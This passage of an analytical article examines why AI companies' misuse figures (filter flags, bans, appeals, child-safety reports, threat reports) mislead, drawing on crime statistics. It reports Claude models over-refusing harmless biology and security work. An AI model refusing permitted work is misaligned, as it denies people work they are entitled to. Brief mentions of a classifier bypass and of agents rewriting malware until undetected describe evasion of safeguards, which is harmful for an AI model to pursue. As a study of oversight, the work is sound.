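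Anthropic's tests make it likely that many of the sessions flagged at launch were legitimate. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would produce many false positives. It then retrained the filter, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its own testing, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If the retrained filter let no misuse through, at least about 85% of the earlier biology flags in that testing were wrong, and precision was at most about 15%. It was probably lower, because some of the remaining flags are on professional researchers whose work Anthropic still blocks as dual-use.

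The problem continued after that update. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) describes refusals as still frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. LatchBio tested the same successor model on biological data analysis and reported that the model refused every long task in LatchBio's benchmarks. Some of those tasks concerned how viruses escape immunity, so by Anthropic's own standard, not all of these refusals were mistakes.

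Other benchmarks try to separate correct refusals from mistaken ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) has 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the first group, the best result among 52 models, but also about 24% of the second, the worst result. Most models wrongly refused under 2%. The Claude models' mistakes were concentrated in harmless questions about risky subjects. The benchmark deliberately includes many of these, so 24% is far above the rate an ordinary user would see. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) uses sets of three prompts that keep the framing of a task the same and change only its biological risk. Without such a breakdown, a model that refuses harmless requests can have the same refusal rate as one that refuses harmful ones.

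### Appeals and overturned bans

Unlike benchmarks, appeals come from real users. Anthropic has published figures for four half-year periods, and the last two columns below are calculated from them.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
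| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

Both rates roughly tripled in 2026. Users won appeals more often, but they filed them about as often as before, with 3.6 appeals per 100 bans in late 2025 and 3.5 in early 2026. The totals fit several explanations. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have issued more bans for reasons that users can easily disprove, for example by showing where they live.

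The columns are shares of appeals and of bans, so neither is a false positive rate, which is the share of all legitimate accounts that are banned. The share of all bans that were overturned is closer to the share that were wrong (one minus precision), but the two are equal only if every wrongly banned user appeals and wins.

Few banned users appeal. In the first half of 2026, about 11 million bans went unchallenged. If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and all the appeals concerned bans from those six months, the number of wrongful bans could be anywhere from 42,000 to about 11 million, or 0.4% to 97% of all bans. The low figure assumes that everyone wrongly banned appealed, and the high figure assumes that none of the users who didn't appeal had done anything wrong.

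The true figure is presumably far from both extremes, but the appeals do little to help estimate it because banned users choose whether to appeal. Someone who tried the free version once may not notice the ban, while a fraudster with hundreds of accounts may appeal the bans on the valuable ones.

The result also depends on who hears the appeal. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes between social media platforms and their EU users that the centre decides as an outside body. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases and overturned 52% of the removals. These decisions concern a different kind of service, and people who take a dispute to an outside body may have unusually good cases. Even so, the gap between 52% and Anthropic's 11% is a reason not to treat a company's overturn rate as its error rate.

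### Confirmed cases as a floor

Flags are more useful once reviewers have checked them. If reviewers go through all 50,895 flags in the example and correctly confirm 900, the service had at least 900 misuse sessions, whatever the false positive rate. This minimum requires no correction formula, and it is better evidence than common sense that some misuse occurred.

Some published figures come close to setting a minimum for the amount of misuse. False hash matches are rare, so Anthropic's 12,614 reports from hash matching mean there were at least roughly that many reportable uploads. Case reports also set a minimum, on a smaller scale. Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that attackers ran with AI shows that at least one such campaign took place, which no flag rate could establish.

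But reviewers also make mistakes, and these distort the count more when misuse is rare, just as a filter's mistakes do. Suppose reviewers recognise all 900 real cases and wrongly confirm only 1% of the 49,995 false flags. They would then report about 1,400 confirmed cases, about 500 of them wrong, when the true total is 1,000. The confirmed count is a reliable floor only if reviewers almost never confirm a legitimate session.

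The floor also rises as a company reviews more of its flags. In the example, a company that reviews half its flags would confirm about 450 cases. If it reviewed all of them, it would confirm 900, even though misuse had not changed.

If reviewers check every flag accurately, they can remove the false positives and divide the 900 confirmed cases by the filter's sensitivity of 90% to get the true total of 1,000. But they can't work out the sensitivity from the flags alone, because the flags don't include the 100 misuse sessions that the filter missed.

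## Why counts change when misuse does not

A filter could show a trend in misuse even if nobody knew its sensitivity, as long as that sensitivity and everything else that affects the count stayed the same. If it caught the same share of misuse in spring and in autumn, a doubling of the correct flags would mean that misuse had doubled, whatever its true level. But AI companies change their filters, rules and products every few months.

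### Seven causes of a changed count

The rows below return to the service with 10 million sessions a month, 1,000 of them misuse, and a filter with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate. One thing changes in each row.

| What changes | What the company counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: legitimate sessions double | Flags | 50,895 | 100,890 |
| Threshold: a lower setting raises the false positive rate to 1% and sensitivity to 95% | Flags | 50,895 | 100,940 |
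| Scope of the rules: the company forbids an activity found in 50,000 legitimate sessions, and the filter flags 90% of them | Flags | 50,895 | 95,645 |
| New products: an image tool adds 2 million legitimate sessions, with a false positive rate of 2.5% | Flags | 50,895 | 100,895 |
| Review capacity: reviewers open 20,000 flags chosen at random instead of 10,000 | Confirmed cases | 177 | 354 |
| Counting rules: the company sends one report per file instead of one per session, with two files in each confirmed session | Reports | 900 | 1,800 |
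| Misuse: misuse sessions double to 2,000 | Flags | 50,895 | 51,790 |

Users behave worse only in the last row, where the count rises by less than 2%. In every other row it roughly doubles. Under the new rule, more behavior counts as misuse because the company now forbids something it used to allow, but users don't act differently.

For confirmed cases, the causes multiply. If reviewers confirm every real case they see and nothing else, then:

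number of reports = sessions × prevalence × sensitivity × share of flags reviewed × reports per case

If traffic doubles, sensitivity rises from 60% to 90%, and the company reviews all its flags instead of half, the number of reports grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 even though prevalence stays the same. Attributing a rise to prevalence therefore requires knowing whether and how the other four factors changed. For raw flags, the mix of legitimate use also has to stay the same, because a filter makes more mistakes on some subjects than on others.

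Outsiders can easily miss some of these changes. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it aims to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find. As those other models improve, a forbidden request can become permitted even though the written rule stays the same. The people who review cases can also change. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, describes a system in which business customers store their own data and by default carry out any human review themselves. A company that hands review to its customers may confirm fewer cases even if the customers' employees behave as before.

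Several causes can act at once, as may have happened when Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold. The causes are easier to separate in the next three cases, because the companies disclosed at least some of what they changed.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that its filters intervened in under 5% of sessions. That figure came from early data, which may not resemble later use, and it combined the filters for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

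Anthropic meant some of these interventions to fall on harmless requests. Requests range from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, with ambiguous, dual-use ones in between. A filter that made no mistakes could start blocking where the ambiguous requests begin. Anthropic starts blocking earlier, within the harmless range, to create a safety margin. The margin catches dangerous requests that look more innocent than they are. It also protects against minor jailbreaks, because a trick that moves the filter's boundary only a little lets through requests in the margin while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

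The company can make the margin wider or narrower, and it made the one on Fable 5 wider than on any earlier model. In biology, it took in almost every query. The number of interventions therefore depended heavily on how cautious Anthropic chose to be, and over the next three months it changed the filters three times:

- On 1 July, Fable 5 returned after US export controls had taken it offline on 12 June. It came back with a new cyber classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. The classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.
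- On 7 August, Anthropic announced the retrained biology filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks (switches to a weaker model) by about 85% in testing.
- On 1 September, it released Fable 5.1 and told users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

The users changed as well. After the relaunch, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and then had to buy credits. Fallback counts from June and September therefore reflect different filters and different users.

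How much the two reductions show about misuse depends on how Anthropic achieved them. A company can narrow the margin, so that the filter intervenes on fewer harmless requests but misses more disguised misuse. It can train a filter that tells harmless requests from misuse more accurately, which need not let more misuse through. Or it can permit something it used to forbid, so that those requests no longer count as misuse.

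In August, Anthropic combined the first two methods. It added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the rules from which it generates the filter's training examples, and the retrained filter's boundary moved closer to the dual-use requests. In September, it used the third as well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, but still not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, which pushed the count up while the new permission pushed it down.

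Anthropic has described both percentages in two ways. Its August announcement reported an 85% drop in all biology-related fallbacks, while its September announcement applied that figure to fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Unless other biology fallbacks also fell, both descriptions can be accurate only if nearly all biology fallbacks were on such harmless requests. The September announcement also refers in one place to 60% fewer false positives and in another to 60% fewer interventions. Some of the interventions that disappeared were on searches for vulnerabilities, which the company now allows, so calling them false positives means judging them partly by the new rule.

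Readers also can't apply the reductions to the launch figure, because Anthropic hasn't published how the fallbacks were split between biology and cybersecurity. If exactly 5% of sessions had a fallback at launch, and each reduction applied equally to sessions, the new rate would be 0.75% with only biology fallbacks or 2% with only cybersecurity fallbacks. The cyber figure also counts interventions per session, not the share of sessions with a fallback. A fall from 50 interventions to 20 per 1,000 sessions could mean that fewer sessions had any, or that the same sessions had fewer each.

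None of these announcements gives a rate of missed misuse on live traffic. For biology, Anthropic reports only a check that the retrained filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. For cybersecurity, the system card reports that the Fable 5.1 filter caught practically all of a set of harmful examples. But Anthropic prepared that set itself, and a real attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets through. The company also tested the filters on real requests for help finding vulnerabilities. It sampled these from traffic flagged by its monitoring probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. The sample therefore excluded any requests the probes missed, so the test can't show how many there were.

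### OpenAI's child-safety reports

OpenAI's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) increased far faster than people's behavior could plausibly have changed. The figures for early 2024 come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, which summarizes a news article, and the later figures come from OpenAI.

| Period | Reports | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
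|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January to June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between the first two periods, the number of reports grew 79-fold but the number of pieces of content grew only 23-fold, mostly because OpenAI put fewer pieces in each report. If it had still put 3.4 pieces in each report in 2025, the same content would have filled about 21,700 reports instead of 75,027. The number of pieces is therefore the better figure to explain.

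In *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, company spokesperson Gaby Raila gave three reasons for the rise: OpenAI had invested towards the end of 2024 in its capacity to review and act on reports, more of its products accepted image uploads, and more people were using them. User growth is the easiest to quantify. In August 2025, the head of ChatGPT announced that the app had four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. If misuse per user stayed the same, that growth would multiply the content by about four and leave a factor of almost six to explain.

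Review capacity could account for much of this, because people at OpenAI check what its classifiers flag. If the company had enough staff in early 2024 to review only a fifth of its flags, reviewing all of them would multiply the confirmed cases by five. The 947 reports from that half-year amount to about five a day, which is very few for such a widely used service. It seems more likely that OpenAI was missing or not reporting most cases than that hardly anyone was offending.

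Image uploads are different because they can increase misuse of the service itself. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload abuse images and ask for detailed descriptions of them, or use them in sexual role-play. Neither is possible in a product that accepts only text. These are real cases of misuse, but they don't show that more people became interested in such material, since the same people may have had the files for years.

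Duplicates also inflate the totals. OpenAI can report the same user or file more than once, and it counts follow-up reports on serious cases. Some people it bans return with new accounts and may be reported again. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* found that only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos NCMEC received from all companies were unique. But duplicates explain a rise only if they become more common. If half the files were repeats in both years, the total would have grown just as fast without them. For duplicates alone to produce the remaining factor of six, OpenAI would need to have reported each file about six times as often as before.

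So misuse per user may have risen, but we can't tell by how much. The rise of 69% from 2025 to 2026 is somewhat easier to interpret, because the number of pieces per report held steady. But if the number of users also grew by 69%, the rate per user didn't change. Counts can also rise because lists of known images grow. NCMEC labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, and a company that checks uploads against a growing list will find more matches even if people upload the same files as the year before.

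### New duties to report and record

A change in the law may have added to OpenAI's total. The US REPORT Act of 2024 requires online services to report the enticement and sex trafficking of children, just as they must report abuse images. Companies sent NCMEC 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the increase directly to the new law and describes the higher total as more realistic. The earlier figure mostly reflected what companies had chosen to report.

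A single company's reports can also raise a count without a change in misuse. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 that connected generative AI with child exploitation, and 1.1 million of them came from Amazon AI Services, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training AI models. Amazon's reports did not record people misusing an AI model, and they contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. About 182,000 of the other reports involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-made abuse material. Counting all 1.5 million reports as cases of this kind would give a figure about eight times too high.

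The same effect appeared nationally in police statistics for England and Wales. *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), a report by Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, estimated that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, and 33% of the violent offences. If a force went from recording 81% of reported crimes to recording all of them, its recorded crime would rise by 23%, even if people committed and reported no more crimes than before. For violent offences, going from 67% to full recording would produce a 49% rise. Recording improved after the inspection, and recorded violence rose steeply. Official statisticians attributed much of that rise to better recording, partly because the national survey of victims showed no comparable increase.

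AI companies are in a similar position to the police here. A company that improves its detection will probably publish a higher number than one that neglects it, and so look as if it has a worse problem.

### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations on Facebook and Instagram, and that for lesser ones it would rely more on users to report a post first. It raised the thresholds for removal, sometimes required several layers of review, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. Because Meta also estimates the prevalence of violations from separate samples, outsiders can compare its removal counts with those estimates.

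In December 2024, Meta removed millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes in the United States fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Across a range of policy areas, Meta acted on less content, found a smaller share of it before a user complained, and received fewer appeals.

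A reader who had only the removals might conclude that Facebook had become better behaved. According to Meta's samples, it had not. Prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation and rose slightly for two:

- Bullying and harassment on Facebook went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed this to a spike in sharing during March.
- Violent and graphic content on Facebook went from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed this partly to more sharing and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes.

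Meta called both increases small. They are small in percentage points, but the second is a relative rise of between 29% and 50%. Meta describes the drop in mistakes for the United States only and gives prevalence for Facebook as a whole, so prevalence could also have risen more in the United States than the overall figure shows.

Meta did not give the size of the falls in removals in this announcement, so it isn't clear how much violating content it stopped removing. Out of every 100 removals in December, 10 to 20 may have been mistakes. Halving the number of mistakes and changing nothing else would reduce removals by only 5% to 10%. Any larger fall would mean that Meta was also leaving up more posts that broke its rules. If it did, few people may have seen those posts, which would explain why prevalence hardly moved.

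Two other counts changed for reasons unrelated to thresholds. Removals of organised hate on Facebook fell because of a bug, which Meta later fixed, and action against spam on Instagram rose after the company adjusted its detection technology. Without Meta's explanation, readers could have mistaken either for a change in what people posted.

### When a trend is informative

Few AI companies publish sampled prevalence, but there is a cheaper way to make counts from two periods comparable. A company can freeze a filter, with its training and threshold unchanged, and run it on the traffic of both periods. Subtracting the identity for the flag rate in the first period from the one in the second gives:

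change in flag rate = change in prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The false positives cancel out, apart from their small effect on the bracket, because there are about as many in both periods. On the service in the first table, a doubling of misuse raises the flag rate by 0.00895 percentage points. Dividing by 0.895 gives the correct increase in prevalence, 0.01 percentage points or 1,000 sessions. An analyst who took the false positive rate to be 0.4% instead of the true 0.5% would get 999 sessions. The same error would make an estimate of the level of misuse badly wrong, as we saw with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

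The false positive rate has to be the same in both periods, even if nobody knows what it is. If it rose from 0.50% to 0.51% because more students were asking about biology, the result would look like about 1,100 more sessions of misuse. Comparing sessions on the same topic, such as biology or programming, removes much of this problem. The products also have to match, since a frozen text filter can't be used to measure misuse of a new image tool.

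If the same filter were used in two periods, any difference in how often it blocked sessions would come from the traffic. Anthropic has made the reverse comparison, applying different filters to the same traffic. It sampled cyber-related sessions from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and compared how often several models' filters blocked them. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, though more than Claude Opus 5's. Because the sessions were the same, the difference must come from the filters.

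A company can easily run an old filter on new traffic, but it can run a new filter on old traffic only if it has kept that traffic. Anthropic deletes almost all stored traffic from its strongest models after 30 days, and it lets some business customers use Fable 5.1 without any retention. The practical solution is to keep the old filter running after its replacement takes over, and to log its flags without acting on them. If Anthropic had done this with the biology filter from June, it could have compared June and September using counts from the same filter.

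Even when a filter has changed, a count can be evidence about misuse if it moves in the opposite direction from what the change should cause. Higher thresholds should reduce removals, so if Meta's removals of some type of content had risen in early 2025, that would have been decent evidence of more violations, provided that traffic and the rules had stayed much the same. Similarly, a rise in cyber interventions per session on Fable 5.1, after a change that Anthropic expected to cut them by 60%, would be hard to attribute to the filter.

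A filter that isn't retrained catches a smaller share of misuse over time, because people who want to misuse the service learn which wordings it blocks, and new methods of attack appear that were not in its training data. The flag rate can then fall while misuse rises. Retraining restores the filter's sensitivity but makes the new figures not directly comparable with the old ones, so the company has to run both versions side by side for a while to link the two sets of figures.

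## Misuse that no filter records

A company that runs an old filter beside its replacement can compare misuse across two periods, but only the misuse that a filter flags. Misuse that both filters miss can grow or shrink without changing either count.

Some of this unrecorded misuse consists of requests that a filter should have stopped but missed. Some falls outside the filter's scope. Anthropic's cyber filters don't cover ordinary fraud, for example, so a request for a convincing letter from a fake bank should not appear in the cyber figures. Other misuse takes place on services that monitor their users less. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it at home, where no company sees the requests.

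These losses multiply:

share of all misuse flagged = share on monitored services × share within a filter's scope × sensitivity within that scope

Suppose 60% of misuse happens on monitored services, 70% of that is within the filters' scope, and the filters catch 90% of the misuse within their scope. They then flag about 38% of all misuse, even though a company that tested its filter could truthfully report a sensitivity of 90%.

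Records can also attribute misuse to the wrong customer. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes data thieves who stole a victim's API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and the traffic was recorded as the victim's. Closing the victim's account would have added one to a count of bans, even though its owner had done nothing wrong.

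### Verification bias

Reviewers can correct a filter's errors only in the sessions they open. On the service with 10 million sessions a month, reviewers who judged all 50,895 flags correctly would confirm 900 cases of misuse. Each row below is consistent with that result.

| Misuse sessions the filter missed | All misuse sessions | Sensitivity | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
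| 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 1.8% | 0.50% |
| 900 | 1,800 | 50% | 1.8% | 0.50% |
| 8,100 | 9,000 | 10% | 1.8% | 0.50% |

The review determines the precision and nearly determines the false positive rate, because the missed sessions are too small a share of the 10 million to change the number of legitimate ones much. It doesn't measure sensitivity, and the true amount of misuse differs ninefold between the first row and the last.

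Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. Doctors usually take tissue samples only from patients whose screening test was positive. If a researcher calculates the test's sensitivity from those patients alone, it appears higher than it is, because most of the cancers the test missed are missing from the data. If no patients with negative tests are sampled, every test appears to have a sensitivity of 100%. The filter above would too, because it flagged all 900 confirmed cases.

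Reviewing some unflagged sessions doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Suppose complaints lead reviewers to 20 of the 100 sessions that the filter missed in the first row. The calculated sensitivity is then 900 out of 920, or 98%, still well above the true 90%. Complaints lead reviewers only to misuse that somebody noticed, and careful offenders try to avoid detection. To avoid this bias, reviewers would have to choose the unflagged sessions at random.

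### The dark figure of crime

Criminologists have worked on this problem since the 1830s, when the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet argued that court records could show trends in crime only if known offences stayed a roughly constant share of all offences. Later writers called the unknown offences the "dark figure".

The FBI has collected national police figures on crime in the United States since 1930, but for decades nobody had an independent count to compare them with. In the mid-1960s, a presidential commission paid for trial surveys that asked people which crimes they had suffered. The answers suggested far more crime than the police had recorded. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) reports that an annual national survey has produced estimates since 1973. Britain followed in 1982 with a survey of crimes from 1981.

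In both surveys, statisticians choose whom to interview without regard to who has called the police. The US survey normally covers about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in 150,000 households (Tapp and Coen, 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*). Statisticians first select metropolitan areas and counties, then addresses within them. Interviewers ask what incidents people experienced in the previous six months, whether the police learned of each one and, if not, why. Some victims fear reprisals, while others think the police would do nothing or consider the matter too trivial.

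The survey for England and Wales uses a list of postal addresses. The interviewer selects one person aged 16 or over at random at each address and may not accept a substitute. According to the Office for National Statistics' *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), interviewers spoke to 31,350 people in the year to March 2026 and asked them about the preceding 12 months.

In that year, victims or others reported only 42% of the crimes that the survey and police figures both cover. In the United States, the share in 2024 was 48% for violent crimes and 30% for property crimes. The preliminary results for 2025 don't include these shares.

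Police figures also distort the mix of crimes, because victims report some crimes much more often than others. Victims in the US survey reported 75% of vehicle thefts to the police but only 25% of other household thefts. The survey estimated almost 13 other thefts for every stolen vehicle, but among reported thefts the ratio was about four to one.

Fraud is probably one of the most common forms of AI misuse, and it has one of the largest dark figures, the term for crime missing from official records. The Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 4.5 million frauds against individuals in England and Wales in the year to June 2026. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly, about one for every 13 incidents. Banks and other firms sent many more through their industry bodies, so the authorities heard of more fraud than that ratio suggests.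 Still, Which?'s *Fraud falls 13% but remains most dominant crime* says that fewer than one in seven frauds reached the police or the reporting service in the year to September 2023.

### When surveys and police figures disagree

*The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) reports that from 2019 to 2020, the US survey's rate of serious violence (rape, robbery and aggravated assault) fell from 7.3 to 5.6 per 1,000 people, while the police rate of violent crime rose from 3.7 to 3.8. If the survey's fall of almost a quarter was real, a reader with only the police figures would have missed it. The pandemic had forced the survey to suspend in-person first interviews, which may have affected the answers.

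The next disagreement was larger and became a political dispute. Police figures initially showed violent crime falling by 2% from 2021 to 2022, while the survey showed it rising by 75%. The FBI later revised its figures, and the police rate now rises slightly, from 3.8 to 4.0. Part of the remaining gap exists because the survey counts crimes by the year of the interview, so much of the violence of late 2021 was counted in 2022. When Lauritsen and Lopez sorted incidents by the date of the crime, the survey rate for 2021 rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per 1,000 residents, which makes the increase in 2022 smaller.

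Both sources estimated that violence fell in 2025. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimated a 9.3% fall in violent crime, and Truman and Tapp's *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (2026) estimated a 25% fall in serious violence.

A victim survey also has errors of its own. Only about half the people selected for the US survey in 2024 took part, and *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) points out that the published margins of error leave out any bias caused by low participation. If victims of violence are harder to reach at home than other people, the estimates will be too low no matter how many people are interviewed.

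Survey estimates also depend on how the questions are worded. In 2024, half the US survey's sample answered the old questionnaire and half answered a redesigned one. The old version produced an estimate of 6.7 million violent crimes and the new one 8.2 million, 23% more. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, found that the gap was generally wider for crimes that victims often don't report, so the old questionnaire had missed some of the dark figure too.

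Splitting the sample also made the estimates less stable. The share of robberies reported to the police appeared to jump from 42% to 73% in a year. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, Asher judged that the smaller sample most likely caused a similar jump for serious violence as a whole.

In England and Wales, the police now record 1.66 offences for every one that survey respondents say the police knew about. This is possible only because the survey misses some offences. It leaves out victims under 16 and people who live outside ordinary households, and it caps how many repeated incidents it counts against the same person. Many victims of domestic violence also don't tell an interviewer about it in their own home.

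### A victim survey of AI misuse

The same method would work well for some harms. Interviewers could ask a random sample of adults whether anyone had defrauded them, impersonated them or made fake sexual images of them. Unlike any one company's logs, their answers would cover harm done with any company's model or with a model on a private computer.

Victims of fraud may not know whether AI played a part. Someone who receives a fluent email from a false bank can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Someone deceived by a cloned voice may never suspect a machine, while another victim may blame AI for a fraud that didn't involve it. Victims' answers therefore have unknown error rates, like flags from an uncalibrated filter. Suppose AI played a part in 5% of frauds, half of those victims realised it, and 10% of the victims of other frauds wrongly blamed AI. Then 12% of all victims would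 say that AI was involved, and most of them would be wrong.

The survey total avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the victim's guess. Fraud in the survey for England and Wales rose by 11% in the year to June 2026, mainly because of bank and credit account fraud. The rise is decent evidence that people suffered more fraud, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of any other change in how criminals work.

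Some victims don't know they are victims. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, that exported victims' WhatsApp conversations and suppressed the read receipts so that nobody would notice. These people couldn't report the crime to a survey interviewer. Household surveys also leave out organisations, though a separate UK survey found that 19% of businesses and 14% of charities had suffered a cybercrime in the past year. Even in a survey of organisations, the number of victims can be ambiguous. In another of Anthropic's cases, attackers broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

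Other misuse has no victim yet. Someone may get help with a pathogen and never grow it, or build an exploit and keep it for later. A survey of victims would miss both cases, just as existing victim surveys miss drug possession.

Surveys also cannot reliably measure rare harms, because their samples include too few victims. The Office for National Statistics prefers police figures for robbery for this reason. It estimates 54,000 robberies a year among about 49 million adults, or roughly 35 incidents in 31,350 interviews. A form of AI misuse that harmed 5,000 adults a year would appear about three times in a sample that size, too few to distinguish a doubling from chance.

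### Counts that follow enforcement

Crimes that no victim reports, such as drug offences, usually enter police records because an officer went looking for them. The Office for National Statistics warns that more proactive policing of drugs or weapons can raise recorded crime without any real change in offending. US drug arrests more than doubled during the 1980s while drug use fell sharply according to the federal household survey, so using arrests to measure drug use would have given the wrong direction for the trend.

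Enforcement effort can also affect the recorded levels of other crimes. Lauritsen and Lopez cite an analysis that attributed part of the rise in police-recorded violence from 1973 to 1992 to more productive police forces. They add that falling staff numbers could have the opposite effect.

Much AI misuse, like drug possession, rarely leads to a complaint. A person who asks a model for malware won't report it, and the victim usually doesn't know which company to tell. The number of cases a company finds therefore depends on where its investigators look. If it assigns a new team to influence operations, it will probably report more of them the next year, and it may report fewer scams if the team's members used to work on those.

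The same caution applies when a company divides its cases by country or type of user. Researchers who study police searches have examined this problem using the hit rate, the share of searches that turn up contraband such as drugs or weapons. The hit rate corresponds to precision and depends on how officers choose whom to search. In the invented example below, two countries have the same number of accounts and the same amount of misuse, but investigators are more suspicious of country B.

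| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Accounts engaged in misuse | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accounts investigated | 500 | 4,000 |
| Misuse confirmed | 300 | 600 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 15% |

The prevalence of misuse is 1% in both country A and country B. Investigators in country A examine an account only when the evidence is strong, so they are usually right. Investigators in country B act on weaker evidence, so more of their suspicions are wrong, but they also confirm more cases. As a result, misuse looks four times as common in country A if judged by hit rate, but twice as common in country B if judged by confirmed cases.

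Police searches can have different hit rates for different groups even when officers apply the same standard to everyone. The standard sets only the weakest case that justifies a search, and the average case can be much stronger in one group than in another. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel made this argument in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2017), using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. A low hit rate, which analysts often read as a sign that officers search a group on thin evidence, can therefore be misleading.

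This matters most to AI companies when they compare types of user. Suppose investigators open every account with at least a 10% chance of misuse. Among 100,000 office workers, 1,000 accounts meet that threshold, each with an 80% chance. Among 100,000 security specialists, 5,000 do, each with a 16% chance, because so much honest security work resembles an attack. Investigators would expect to confirm 800 cases in each group, with hit rates of 80% and 16%. If they also miss 200 cases in each, prevalence is again 1% in both, and the hit rates differ only because office workers' misuse is easier to tell apart from their ordinary work.

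### Threat reports as case series

Medical journals sometimes publish a case series, which describes several patients with the same condition without a comparison group. Doctors can learn from it what the condition looks like and how it develops, but not how common it is, because the authors chose which patients to include.

AI companies' threat reports are evidence of the same kind. Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas from cyberattacks and scams to biological misuse. The company says these cases "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic had to discover each case and then find it interesting enough to publish. A scam that thousands of people attempt could be too routine to include.

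One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misuse occurs. The Russian-linked group, for example, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the program and tested it again until nothing detected it. Without such a case, defenders can only guess whether anyone outside a laboratory works this way. Knowing the order of the steps also helps them decide where to intervene, and the case shows that attackers can do at least this much. Another operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access codes that developers had left inside. Security teams now have reason to plan for searches on that scale, even if few people carry them out.

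Percentages calculated from the published cases are much weaker evidence. Anthropic writes that in most of the cyber operations it describes, AI directly carried out or coordinated attacks rather than only answering questions. If investigators find such operations more novel, they will publish more of them, so these operations could make up most of the published cases but only a small minority of all cyber misuse. The company also reports that this way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, which could be true even if it found only one case in each class.

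A longer report next time would not necessarily mean more misuse. If a country, method or model is missing from the report, that is also only weak evidence that it wasn't involved in misuse. Anthropic can't report an operation it never discovered, and the most skilful operators are presumably the hardest to discover.

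## Deterrence and displacement

A company's count of interventions can also fall because people stop sending requests that its filter would flag. Some give up on misuse because they expect the service to stop or catch them. This is deterrence, and it reduces the total amount of misuse. Others take their misuse to another tool, time, method or target, which is displacement. Undetected misuse also lowers the count, but it is a failure of the filter, because the misuse still happens on the service without triggering it.

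### The same count from opposite filters

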